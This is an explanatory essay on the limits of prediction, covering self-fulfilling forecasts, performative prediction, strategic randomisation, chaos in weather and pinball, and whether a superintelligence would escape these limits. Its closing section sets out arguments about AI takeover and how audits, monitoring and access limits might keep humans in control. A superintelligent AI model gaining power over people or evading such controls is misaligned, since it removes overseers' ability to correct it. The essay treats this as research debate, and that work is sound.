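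Self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to detect because events seem to confirm them. In Merton's main example, white trade unionists excluded black workers because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers could then find work only by breaking strikes, which seemed to prove the unionists right. But in industries where unions admitted black workers, black strikebreakers virtually disappeared.

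Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Psychologists have tested this in schools by telling teachers that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, had unusual potential. Any later difference between those pupils and their classmates must come from the teachers' expectations or from chance. Nobody can run such an experiment on banks, so economic historians check whether a bank's finances and outside shocks explain its failure. If those factors don't explain it, the historians consider a self-fulfilling panic plausible. This method has the same weakness as measuring luck by unexplained variance, because the historians may lack the relevant facts.

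Reflexivity matters for forecasts that people see or act on. It can't explain most of the prediction errors in the studies of individual lives, because the families in the Fragile Families Challenge and the Dutch residents in PreFer never saw the predictions about them.

### When a public forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reflexivity makes economic forecasting impossible, since any authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes two responses to him from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and the other by Herbert Simon on elections. Both showed that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the public's reaction in advance.

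Suppose that candidate A would get 45% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a forecaster publishes a share of x, some voters react, and A gets

R(x) = 0.35 + 0.2x

| Published forecast | A's actual share |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 45% | 44% |
| 43.75% | 43.75% |

Suppose candidate A would get 45% of the vote if no forecast were published. Publishing a forecast of a tie changes nothing, but each point that a forecast puts A below 50% lowers A's share by a fifth of a point, because a few supporters abandon a candidate who seems likely to lose. If a forecaster publishes 45%, A gets 44%, and the forecast is wrong by a point. The correct public forecast x must equal A's share after supporters react to it, so x = 0.35 + 0.2x, which gives 43.75%.

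At least one forecast will match the result after people react to it if their reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never causes a jump in the result. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so the gap between forecast and result must be zero at some point as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction.

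This conclusion is too optimistic, because the forecaster also has to know R. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that R includes how far people believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that no one can find. If voters react only half as strongly as the forecaster assumes, A's share is 0.40 + 0.1x. Publishing 43.75% then produces 44.4%, and the correct forecast would also have been 44.4%. The error is small here because voters react weakly, and misjudging a stronger reaction would produce a larger error.

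There may also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If all the depositors are trackers and fully believe the forecaster, the forecaster can announce either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" and be right. No amount of information about the bank's loans will show which forecast is correct, because the outcome depends on which one the forecaster announces.

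Later economists built on the 1954 results. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the results influenced John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations are correct on average. Modigliani and Simon both came to view that theory unfavourably. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Other critics reject the assumption of continuity, because people often act only when a forecast passes some threshold.

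### A forecast that is always wrong

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) gives the best-known example of a threshold, using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. In a simple version, the bar has 100 regulars, who all go if the published forecast is below 60 and all stay at home otherwise. No published forecast can be correct, because any number below 60 brings in all 100 people and any number from 60 up brings in nobody.

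Publishing a randomly chosen forecast solves part of the problem. Suppose the forecaster announces 59 on about 59% of nights and 60 on the rest. The average forecast is then 59.4, and so is the average attendance. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that something similar is always possible, however abruptly people react. The forecaster doesn't need to know the reaction in advance:

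1. The forecaster publishes a forecast, observes the result and records the error.
2. An algorithm uses the record to choose the next forecast so that new errors tend to offset old ones. It is designed to work even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.
3. After n rounds, the forecaster picks one of the n past forecasting rules at random each time a new forecast is due.

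The remaining bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ √n, so it takes 100 times as many rounds to reduce it tenfold.

However, this kind of accuracy is no use to the bar's owner, because the forecast misses by 41 people on some nights and by 60 on the others. The errors cancel only in an average over both forecasts, 59 and 60. Anyone who looked at the two separately would see that the bar is full whenever the forecast is 59. The regulars would presumably notice this too and react differently.

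Real crowds are often easier to forecast because people have different thresholds. If the regulars' thresholds are spread evenly between 40 and 80, a forecast of 57 keeps away everyone whose threshold is 57 or lower, and about 57 people come. Each person still reacts abruptly, but total attendance changes almost smoothly with the forecast. The objection to continuity is therefore strongest when everyone has the same threshold or a single official makes the decision.

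### Why the most accurate forecast may not be the honest one

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt published *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that founded this field of research. They distinguish two ways in which a model can be the best available. Let L(a, b) be the average error of model a in the world that results from using model b. Then

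- a model s is performatively stable if L(s, s) ≤ L(m, s) for every alternative model m
- a model o is performatively optimal if L(o, o) ≤ L(m, m) for every alternative model m

A stable model is the best one for the data that arise after its own release, so those data give no reason to replace it. But releasing another model might have changed the world in a way that made prediction easier. To check whether a stable model is optimal, researchers would have to know what would have happened under each alternative.

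For example, suppose a trusted agency publishes the same failure risk p for each of many similar banks. Depositors react, and each bank's actual chance of failing within a year becomes 0.1 + 0.8p.

| Published risk | Actual risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast is calibrated, and it is stable. It is also the least accurate forecast the agency could publish, with an R² of zero. Announcing that every bank is safe, or that every bank will fail, gives a much better Brier score, though neither statement is quite true. The two announcements score equally well, so an agency that cared only about its Brier score would have no reason to prefer the one that saves the banks to the one that destroys them.

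The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every scoring rule with this property can lose it when forecasts affect events. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the probability it brings about.

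Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to predict well. Learning means finding patterns in the world as it is, and steering means pushing the world towards a more predictable state. A video site that predicts someone will like a clip and puts it at the top of the page does some of both. A high accuracy score alone doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from each. The predictability ceiling also becomes ambiguous, because it depends on which forecast people have seen.

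### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with a changing world by retraining their models on the latest data. If the model itself causes part of the change, each new version changes the data again. The 2020 paper gives conditions under which the process settles at a stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the main one as

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects the training signal, and γ how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit. For a forecast of a single number scored by squared error, the condition holds when a one-point change in the forecast changes the outcome by less than one point.

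The election example easily meets this condition. If the forecaster publishes 45%, the result is 44%. If the forecaster then publishes 44% for the next identical election, the result is 43.8%. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining gap between the forecast and 43.75%, so the forecasts soon settle near that figure.

The predictions also settle in the banking example, but with a much worse result. An agency that starts by publishing a risk of 0% sees 10% of the banks fail, so it publishes 10% the next year. As it keeps publishing the previous year's failure rate, the rate rises to 18%, 24% and 30%, and approaches 50%. Each update corrects the previous year's underestimate but causes more banks to fail. An analyst who saw only the published risks and failure rates would conclude that the agency was becoming better calibrated.

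In the bar with different thresholds, the forecasts never settle if the forecaster keeps publishing the last attendance as the next forecast. A forecast of 58 brings 55 people, a forecast of 55 brings 62 or 63, and a forecast of 63 brings only 42 or 43. A forecast of about 57 would be correct, but the published forecasts move further and further away from it.

Perdomo notes that schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such abrupt effects as common in practice and an obstacle to the usual proofs that retraining settles. Perdomo's randomised method avoids this obstacle but guarantees only stability. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends this work to language models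 and reports similar results on stability.

### Evidence from share prices and elections

In financial markets, people have a direct incentive to act on a good forecast. If investors learn that a share worth $100 today will be worth $110 next week, they buy it until the price is close to $110, so the predicted rise happens right away. Publishing research on patterns in share prices should therefore weaken those patterns.

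McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, using 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the period each original study covered, investments based on these variables earned on average 26% less between the end of that period and the study's publication, and 58% less after publication.

The first drop can't be due to publication, and probably arose at least partly because some of the original patterns were flukes. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors learning from the research. On average, though, about two-fifths of the original return remained. Returns were higher where the shares were risky or hard to trade, which suggests that people can eliminate a pattern by acting on a forecast only when doing so is easy and carries little risk.

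Evidence about elections is weaker. Polls can produce a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the leader, or an underdog effect, in which they move towards the candidate who is behind. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concern for fairness, and note that researchers disagree about how strong each is. *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* found surprisingly little research on the bandwagon effects of polls.

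A forecast could also change who votes. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) ran experiments on forecasts that give each candidate's chance of winning. These forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. Stating a forecast this way can make a small lead look like a foregone conclusion. If forecasts of the vote typically miss by two points, a candidate expected to get 52% has about an 84% chance of winning.

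The experiments do not show how many people stay at home in a real election. But even a noticeable effect on turnout would change the vote only slightly. If 2% of the supporters of a candidate with 52% stayed at home, and all the other side's supporters voted, the candidate would still get 51.5%. That shift could decide a very close election, but it would hardly affect the accuracy of vote forecasts. Forecasts based on polls have been very accurate even though the public could read them. Late polls also include some of the public's reaction, since some of their respondents have seen earlier polls.

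Prediction markets can also affect events by giving people a reason to interfere. In October 2025, traders were betting on which words executives of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would use in a call about the company's results. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, mentioned the market and read out the remaining words, including "Bitcoin" and "staking". The market influenced what he said, whether or not he believed its prices. This case was trivial, but anyone who can easily decide an outcome could profit by betting on it first. This is harder to do with a national election, because no single trader controls the result.

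### Opponents who try not to be predicted

Voters and investors who react to a forecast don't usually intend to make it wrong, but an opponent in a game or a war may. The simplest model of this is matching pennies, in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal them. The first player, the matcher, wins the other's penny if the coins match, and the second player, the hider, wins if they differ.

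A hider with any habit will lose money to a matcher who discovers it. If the hider chooses heads 60% of the time, the matcher can always choose heads, win 60% of the rounds and gain 0.2 pennies per round on average. To avoid this, the hider must choose heads exactly half the time, with no pattern. The same reasoning applies to the matcher, so both should choose at random.

The hider's best strategy is to let chance decide. The matcher then can't expect to be right more than 50% of the time, even with full knowledge of the hider's character, childhood and strategy. This unpredictability is deliberate, unlike that of a chance event such as the death of Bella's father.

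In some games, the best strategy uses uneven odds. Suppose the hider loses three pennies when both coins show heads and one when both show tails, and wins one when they differ. The hider's best strategy is then to choose heads a third of the time. If h is the hider's chance of choosing heads, the matcher expects 3h − (1 − h) from playing heads and (1 − h) − h from playing tails, and these are equal only when h is one-third. A forecaster who always predicts tails will be right 67% of the time, but can't tell which rounds will be heads, so R² is still zero.

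People are imperfect at producing randomness. When Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up sequences of coin flips, the first seven flips helped slightly in predicting the eighth. A better predictor could therefore gain an advantage over someone who improvises. Tossing a real coin removes that advantage unless the predictor can observe or calculate the toss.

Deliberate randomness matters less in large groups. If each of the bar's 100 regulars independently went with a probability of 60%, nobody could predict who would come on a particular night, but attendance would be between 50 and 70 on most nights. In a contest between two armies or two companies, by contrast, there may be only one decision to predict.

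### Is war in the error term?

The political scientist Erik Gartzke applied a related argument to war in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). He starts from James Fearon's observation that settling a dispute by war uses up lives and resources. If two governments knew how a war would end, both would be better off agreeing to a similar settlement without fighting. One explanation for why they still fight is that each has private information about its strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff.

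Gartzke then asks what could distinguish the disputes that lead to war from those that don't. Governments can allow for a fact in their offers if both know it, and it can't affect their decisions if neither does. That leaves one side's misjudgement of how little the other will accept. Rational governments are right on average, so their mistakes must be unsystematic, like the error term in a statistical model. He compares a government to an archer who allows for the wind but still can't hit the same spot every time.

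In his example, two countries are dividing $100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war and taking everything. War would cost country A $20, so A expects to gain $30 by fighting. B knows its own cost, but A knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to some maximum C. A demands a sum, and B either accepts or goes to war.

Gartzke calculated that war would break out half the time. Four years later, Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected the mathematics. A bears part of the cost of war, so it demands less than he had assumed:

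A's best demand = 40 + C ÷ 2

chance of war = 1/2 − 10 ÷ C

If C is $50, A demands $65. B prefers to fight if its own cost is below $15, so the chance of war is 30%. If C is $40, the chance is 25%.

The correction makes the theory harder to test. Researchers can't check whether half of serious crises end in war, because the expected share depends on costs they can hardly measure. But the correction doesn't change the main argument, which is that a forecaster who knows only what A knows can't tell which 30% of these crises will end in war.

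War can still be predictable in general, because most pairs of countries have no serious dispute and predicting peace between them is easy. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pairs are in a crisis like this one and 30 of them go to war. A forecaster who gives every pair in a crisis a 30% risk, and every other pair a risk of zero, has an AUC above 0.99 without being able to tell which crises will lead to war. A study can therefore report a high AUC for predicting war without contradicting Gartzke.

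His argument also depends on governments being rational. If leaders are systematically overconfident, an outsider who knows this could predict some wars better than they can. Coletta and Gartzke acknowledge newer models that don't rely on private information, and cite Jonathan Kirshner's informal critique of the private-information explanation. Wars with causes other than private information might leave forecasters more evidence.

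The most important objection for prediction, which Gartzke partly concedes, is that B's cost is hidden from A but isn't random. A spy who learned that it was $10 would know that a demand of $65 would lead to war. Gartzke accepts that access to private information might make prediction possible. His error term is therefore irreducible only for someone with A's information, much as Charles's grades were for someone with the survey. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player who tosses a coin has made no decision beforehand that a spy could discover.

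### What secrecy can and cannot do

Keeping a forecast secret stops the public from reacting to it, but the forecast can still change the outcome if someone who knows it acts on it. A pollster who tells nobody can predict 45% for candidate A and be right, and a forecaster who says nothing to the bar's regulars doesn't have to find a number that will still be correct after they react to it. But a trader who buys shares because of a secret forecast moves the price. A risk score that only a judge sees can also change whether a defendant is rearrested, because the judge may keep the defendant in jail.

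Keeping a prediction secret doesn't make it more accurate against an opponent who tosses a coin. In matching pennies, a hider who does this isn't reacting to a forecast and doesn't need to know that one exists, so the matcher will be right only half the time even if every prediction stays secret.

In Gartzke's example, a spy needs both information and secrecy to predict war correctly. Suppose the spy knows that B's cost is $10 and that A is about to demand $65, and therefore predicts war. The prediction comes true if the spy keeps quiet, but if A hears it and learns the reason, A can demand just under $60, which B will accept, and the prediction is wrong. A then does better than it could have expected from the original demand, and B does slightly better than it would have by fighting.

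## Which of these limits would a superintelligence also face?

The spy in Gartzke's example can predict a war that neither government foresees, because the spy knows one more fact. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It might also know more facts, but its most certain advantage would be better reasoning. How much better reasoning would help depends on why today's predictions fail.

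| What would remove the error | Examples | Would a superintelligence still make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better inference from the same data | Forecasters' bias and noise | Mostly not |
| More measurement: extra cases | The effect of a landlord who builds a gym | Yes, unless it had learned the effect elsewhere |
| More measurement: facts that someone could record | Lola's helpful neighbour, Dutch residents' plans for children | Yes, until it got the facts |
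| Measurement that is impossible in practice | What made the newborn cloned fish differ | Yes, with any instruments now in sight |
| Nothing before the event | The moves of an opponent who uses a quantum random-number generator | Yes |

In the model of Satopää and colleagues, bias and noise accounted for about four-fifths of the error of untrained people working alone to forecast politics. The best human forecasters make much less error from bias and noise, and AI systems have so far only matched them, so nobody knows how much of it a better reasoner could still remove.

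Reasoning can't fully replace missing cases. If only two children in the data had a landlord who built them a gym, even a perfect statistician would be very unsure of the gym's effect without already knowing how that sort of help affects children.

Better instruments can also make chance events predictable. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that a coin toss is random to a person watching it but not to a robot with a high-speed camera. Chaos theory gives a partial answer to how far better instruments could improve prediction.

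### Chaos and the forecasting horizon

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time t is about δ₀ × e^(λt). A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, which gives

horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance ÷ initial error)

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of precision, so each tenfold gain in precision extends it by the same amount of time, 2.3 ÷ λ, although the first gain may be easy and the sixth extremely hard.

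Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Because the disks are curved, two balls on slightly different paths leave a disk at different angles, and the gap between them grows at least fivefold by the next bounce. λ is then ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce, and the formula gives these horizons:

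| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |

A millionfold gain in precision, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball, on the mistaken ground that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out greater precision than the width of an atom. The principle allows much greater precision for something as heavy as a pinball. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could have a starting error of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. But that extra precision would let a forecaster predict only ten more bounces.

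Heninger wrote about pinball for a project on chaos at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. Heninger and Johnson (2023) give the general argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They imagine an intelligence that has unlimited memory and computing power but still has to obey the laws of physics, so any limit on it would also apply to every weaker intelligence. Its measurements would have some error, and a chaotic system would amplify that error until the forecast was useless. Laplace's imagined intellect escapes this problem only because it knows every position and force exactly.

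### Do societies amplify errors?

Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the motion is not. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superintelligence might be much better than people at finding such regularities and at giving accurate probabilities for events it couldn't foresee.

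Heninger and Johnson reply that this doesn't always work. Some chaotic systems can settle into several different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start, and in others the averages themselves change unpredictably, so an average from one period may be a poor guide to the next. Social statistics can have the same problem. In the experiment by Macy and colleagues, for example, the parties swapped sides between worlds.

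A more basic objection is that chaos in pinball or the weather doesn't establish chaos in politics. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) looks for chaos at every scale, from molecules to societies. There is good evidence of it in some single nerve cells and small networks of them. Researchers agree that whole-brain activity is chaotic during an epileptic seizure but disagree about normal activity. During a seizure, uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so measuring the brain a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about eight seconds.

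A good deal of behaviour must be insensitive to what individual nerve cells do, since people go to work on Monday whatever those cells did on Sunday night. The page covers little about chaos in societies beyond noting that traffic flow can vary chaotically and that chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in financial markets. It leaves open whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history.

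Nobody has measured λ for an election or a diplomatic crisis, or shown that a single growth rate describes either. Early differences shrank in van de Rijt's experiments but tend to last in the Pólya urn. We therefore can't use the formula to calculate how far ahead anyone could predict politics. But it implies that if a social process is chaotic, greater intelligence will bring sharply diminishing returns in predicting it.

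### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best place to test claims about limits to prediction, because meteorologists have made forecasts for decades and can check them every day. The idea that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead comes from the 1960s. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to an extrapolation from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days.

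In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that fluids with motion at many scales have a prediction horizon that no reduction in the initial error can extend. This limit is stricter than the horizon formula, which implies that better measurements always allow somewhat longer predictions. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula applies only to errors smaller than the fluid's smallest swirls, which is far more precise than any weather forecast could be. Larger errors spread from small swirls to bigger ones, and small swirls turn over faster.

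A rough calculation shows why this creates a fixed limit. In a turbulent fluid, the time a swirl takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so a swirl half as large takes 0.63 times as long. Suppose an error takes about one turnover to spread to swirls twice as large, and the largest swirls take five days to turn over. A forecaster who can observe only the largest swirls can then predict five days ahead. Observing swirls half that size adds 3.1 days, and halving the size again adds 2.0. Observing ten sizes gives 13.4 days in total, and observing infinitely many would give only 13.5. The real atmosphere doesn't follow this rule at its largest scales, so the calculation illustrates the argument but doesn't prove the two-week limit.

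### What AI weather models have changed

One supposed limit on weather forecasting applied only to a particular method. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that nearly matched today. AI models instead learn general patterns of how weather changes, and can apply what happened in one region to another. They now learn from about 40 years of records and outperform the best physics-based models on many measures.

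These models also lack the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that omit small, fast motions. They tested the idea on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained on all the variables reproduced the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of models trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. The models trained only on slow variables had learned the average effect of the fast ones without tracking them.

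They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, a set of four AI models that forecast in steps of different lengths. Forecasts from the version with 24-hour steps were useful for 9.3 days, and those from the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. Some of this drop may instead come from accumulated mistakes, since the one-hour version feeds its own output back into itself 24 times as often. Either way, an ideal predictor would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. The loss is therefore learning error, which a superintelligence might avoid.

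Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model, to match what actually happened as closely as possible. In 732 forecasts for 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of forecasts, adjusted to match 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

But Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find these starting conditions. In a chaotic model, small changes at the start have large effects later, so someone who knows the outcome can adjust the start to steer the model towards it. The adjustments may also have corrected GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the average reduction in its error peaked at 21% on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62%. They argue that the atmosphere must still be predictable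 for about a month at large scales, or no starting conditions would work so well. They may be right, but nobody has yet found such conditions in advance, and the two-week limit still holds for real forecasts.

### The hurricane limit that gave way

Hurricane forecasters have already passed one proposed limit on their accuracy, an error of 120 nautical miles, which researchers suggested in 1998 (Landsea and Cangialosi, 2018). The US National Hurricane Center's average error in predicting an Atlantic storm's position three days ahead fell from about 300 nautical miles in 1990 to 100 in 2016. The same 2018 paper, *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*, reported that progress seemed to have slowed or stopped after 2012. It suggested that a limit was near or already reached, but warned that five years was too short for a proper statistical test.

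Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its model forecasts a storm's path and strength three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. The model uses data about 100 times coarser than traditional models of storm strength use, although researchers had considered fine detail essential. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the model indicated that Hurricane Isaias could form a full week before it did. Forecasters still have to choose between models, because a single model's predictions can change wildly from one run to the next.

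The gain came largely from better inference, and it is fairly small in terms of the horizon formula. Landsea and Cangialosi used an estimate that track errors double every 40 hours. At that rate, an extra day equals reducing the initial error by about a third. The improvement shows that it is risky to infer a ceiling from a few years of stalled progress, though it does not contradict Lorenz's limit, which concerns much longer forecasts.

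### How predictable are people's movements?

A well-known ceiling on predicting human behaviour has also changed under scrutiny. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) used three months of phone records from 50,000 people to estimate how accurately anyone could predict a person's location in the next hour. It used the entropy method that Bagrow and colleagues later applied to tweets. The average entropy was about 0.8 bits, slightly less uncertainty than a choice between two equally likely places, and the estimated ceiling on accuracy was 93%.

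Much of that 93% comes from people staying put. If someone changes location twice a day, predicting that they will be where they were an hour earlier is right 22 times out of 24, or 92% of the time. *An Alternative Approach to the Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2017) used location data from 604 people in Copenhagen and found a lower ceiling of 71% for predicting where each person would go next when they moved.

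*A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility* (Smith, Wieser and colleagues, 2014) also lowered the ceiling. The original calculation treated every place a person had ever visited as a possible next location, even one across the country. Counting only places the person could reach in time lowered the ceiling by 11–24%, with locations defined as squares about 100 metres wide.

*Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) reports that neural networks predicted people's movements more accurately than the supposed maximum. It concludes that the usual method misses long-term patterns and so overestimates entropy.

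All these ceilings apply to predictors that know only a person's past locations. A superintelligence that could also read the person's calendar would know about a dentist's appointment across town that couldn't be inferred from their earlier journeys.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a limit that doesn't depend on measurement at all. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argues as follows:

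1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what they will discover only later, because anyone who could state the discovery now would already have made it.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history, to the extent that it depends on such discoveries.

A forecaster in 1930 could not have described the politics of nuclear deterrence without knowing about nuclear fission, which scientists discovered in 1938. Popper didn't think this kind of limit ruled out all social prediction, since economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions.

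Popper's argument still allows some forecasts about discoveries, because a forecaster can predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. Tetlock's experts could estimate which countries would build nuclear weapons, and forecasters gave a probability that AI would solve a Millennium Problem without knowing the proof. A superintelligence could also predict many human discoveries by making them first. But it couldn't do this for its own later discoveries, and if those came to shape history more than human ones, Popper's argument would fully apply to it.

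### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

A superintelligence would also be part of the world it was predicting. If its actions affected the economy, it could not forecast the economy without forecasting its own decisions, which would depend partly on the forecast. Like the trusted forecaster in a bank run, it might find several forecasts that would each come true if it acted on them, so picking one would in effect mean choosing the outcome.

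Prediction becomes harder if there are several superintelligences. Suppose two companies each have one, and each system tries to predict the other's next move by simulating it in full. A full simulation of the rival has to include the rival's simulation of the first system, which includes a simulation of the rival, and so on without end. Each system must therefore stop somewhere and approximate, though a much more powerful system may still predict a weaker one very well. If their interests conflict, each can also make itself harder to predict by choosing its moves at random.

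Popper extended his argument to societies of interacting predictors, claiming that even they could not foresee their own future knowledge. Competition may also remove ordinary patterns, as it does in share prices, and AI Impacts calls financial markets "anti-inductive" for this reason. A lone superintelligence in such a market could exploit patterns that no human had noticed, but if there were ten, they would find many of the same patterns and their trades would remove them, leaving price changes that were hard for any of them to predict.

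These systems might cooperate instead, for example by publishing their plans in a form that others could check. Their behaviour would then be easier to predict than that of human governments. Having several superintelligences therefore limits prediction most where they compete and can keep secrets.

### Missing data or chance?

The best argument that today's ceilings mostly reflect missing data is that the right information has often raised them. Two questions about people's plans raised the ceiling on predicting births in the Netherlands, and therapy notes raised it for returns to prison. Even the largest studies have recorded only a small part of what affects people's lives, and none has combined medical records, private messages, finances and relationships for a whole population. Better methods have also exceeded claimed limits on predicting weather, hurricanes and human movement. *Chaos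 alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that there is no principled reason to think humans have already found most of the regularity in the world.

The best argument that chance limits prediction is that rich data have so often added little. Two years of phone tracking did not improve predictions of Danish students' grades, and millions of extra cases barely improved predictions of Dutch births. Cloned fish and Music Lab's songs had different outcomes even when they started from nearly identical conditions. Some of the most impressive gains in accuracy also came from waiting for early results, such as the first ten answers in the experiment by Macy and colleagues, which did not exist when the experiment began.

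Each argument is compatible with the evidence for the other. In the Dutch predictions of births, for example, the error that known biological chance doesn't explain could come from either missing information or other chance events.

The two sides disagree about how small differences develop. If small differences usually die out, outcomes depend mainly on large, lasting facts such as health, income and intentions. Someone could record these facts in advance, so a superintelligence with enough data would predict far better than anyone does now. If these differences usually grow, outcomes depend on details too slight or too brief to record, and a superintelligence would gain little beyond the ability to predict further ahead.

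The evidence suggests that the answer depends on the outcome. Household income changes slowly enough that one earlier measurement predicts it fairly well six years ahead. The parties' positions on unfamiliar issues depended heavily on who happened to answer first. Nobody has been able to observe enough repetitions of wars, revolutions and most elections to tell whether they behave more like household income or more like the parties' positions.

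## How much does power depend on prediction?

If wars and revolutions depend on details too small to record, a superintelligence could not foresee them much better than people do. Some writers conclude that it could not gain much power over people either. Others disagree. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for the view that an AI might rapidly reach a dominant position over humanity.

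### The argument from unpredictability

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the fear of superintelligence as the fear that more capability will give AI systems more power, and that enough power will lead to a loss of human control. People who hold this fear doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent the gain in power with tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what each system may access.

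Limits on prediction are one of their reasons for thinking this task manageable. The argument runs roughly as follows, though they leave the last step mostly implicit:

1. An AI would gain power over people largely by outdoing them at tasks such as forecasting events and persuading others.
2. These tasks have a high irreducible error, and trained people are already close to the limit.
3. An AI therefore can't do them much better than people who have AI tools of their own.
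4. A small lead brings little extra power, so people can stay in control.

Heninger makes a similar inference from chaos, arguing that an agent that can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently.

The first step leaves out some sources of power. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis, but war is an obvious way for one side to overpower another. They also think superhuman speed matters in only a few real tasks, such as controlling nuclear reactors, and that people can build narrow automatic tools for those tasks.

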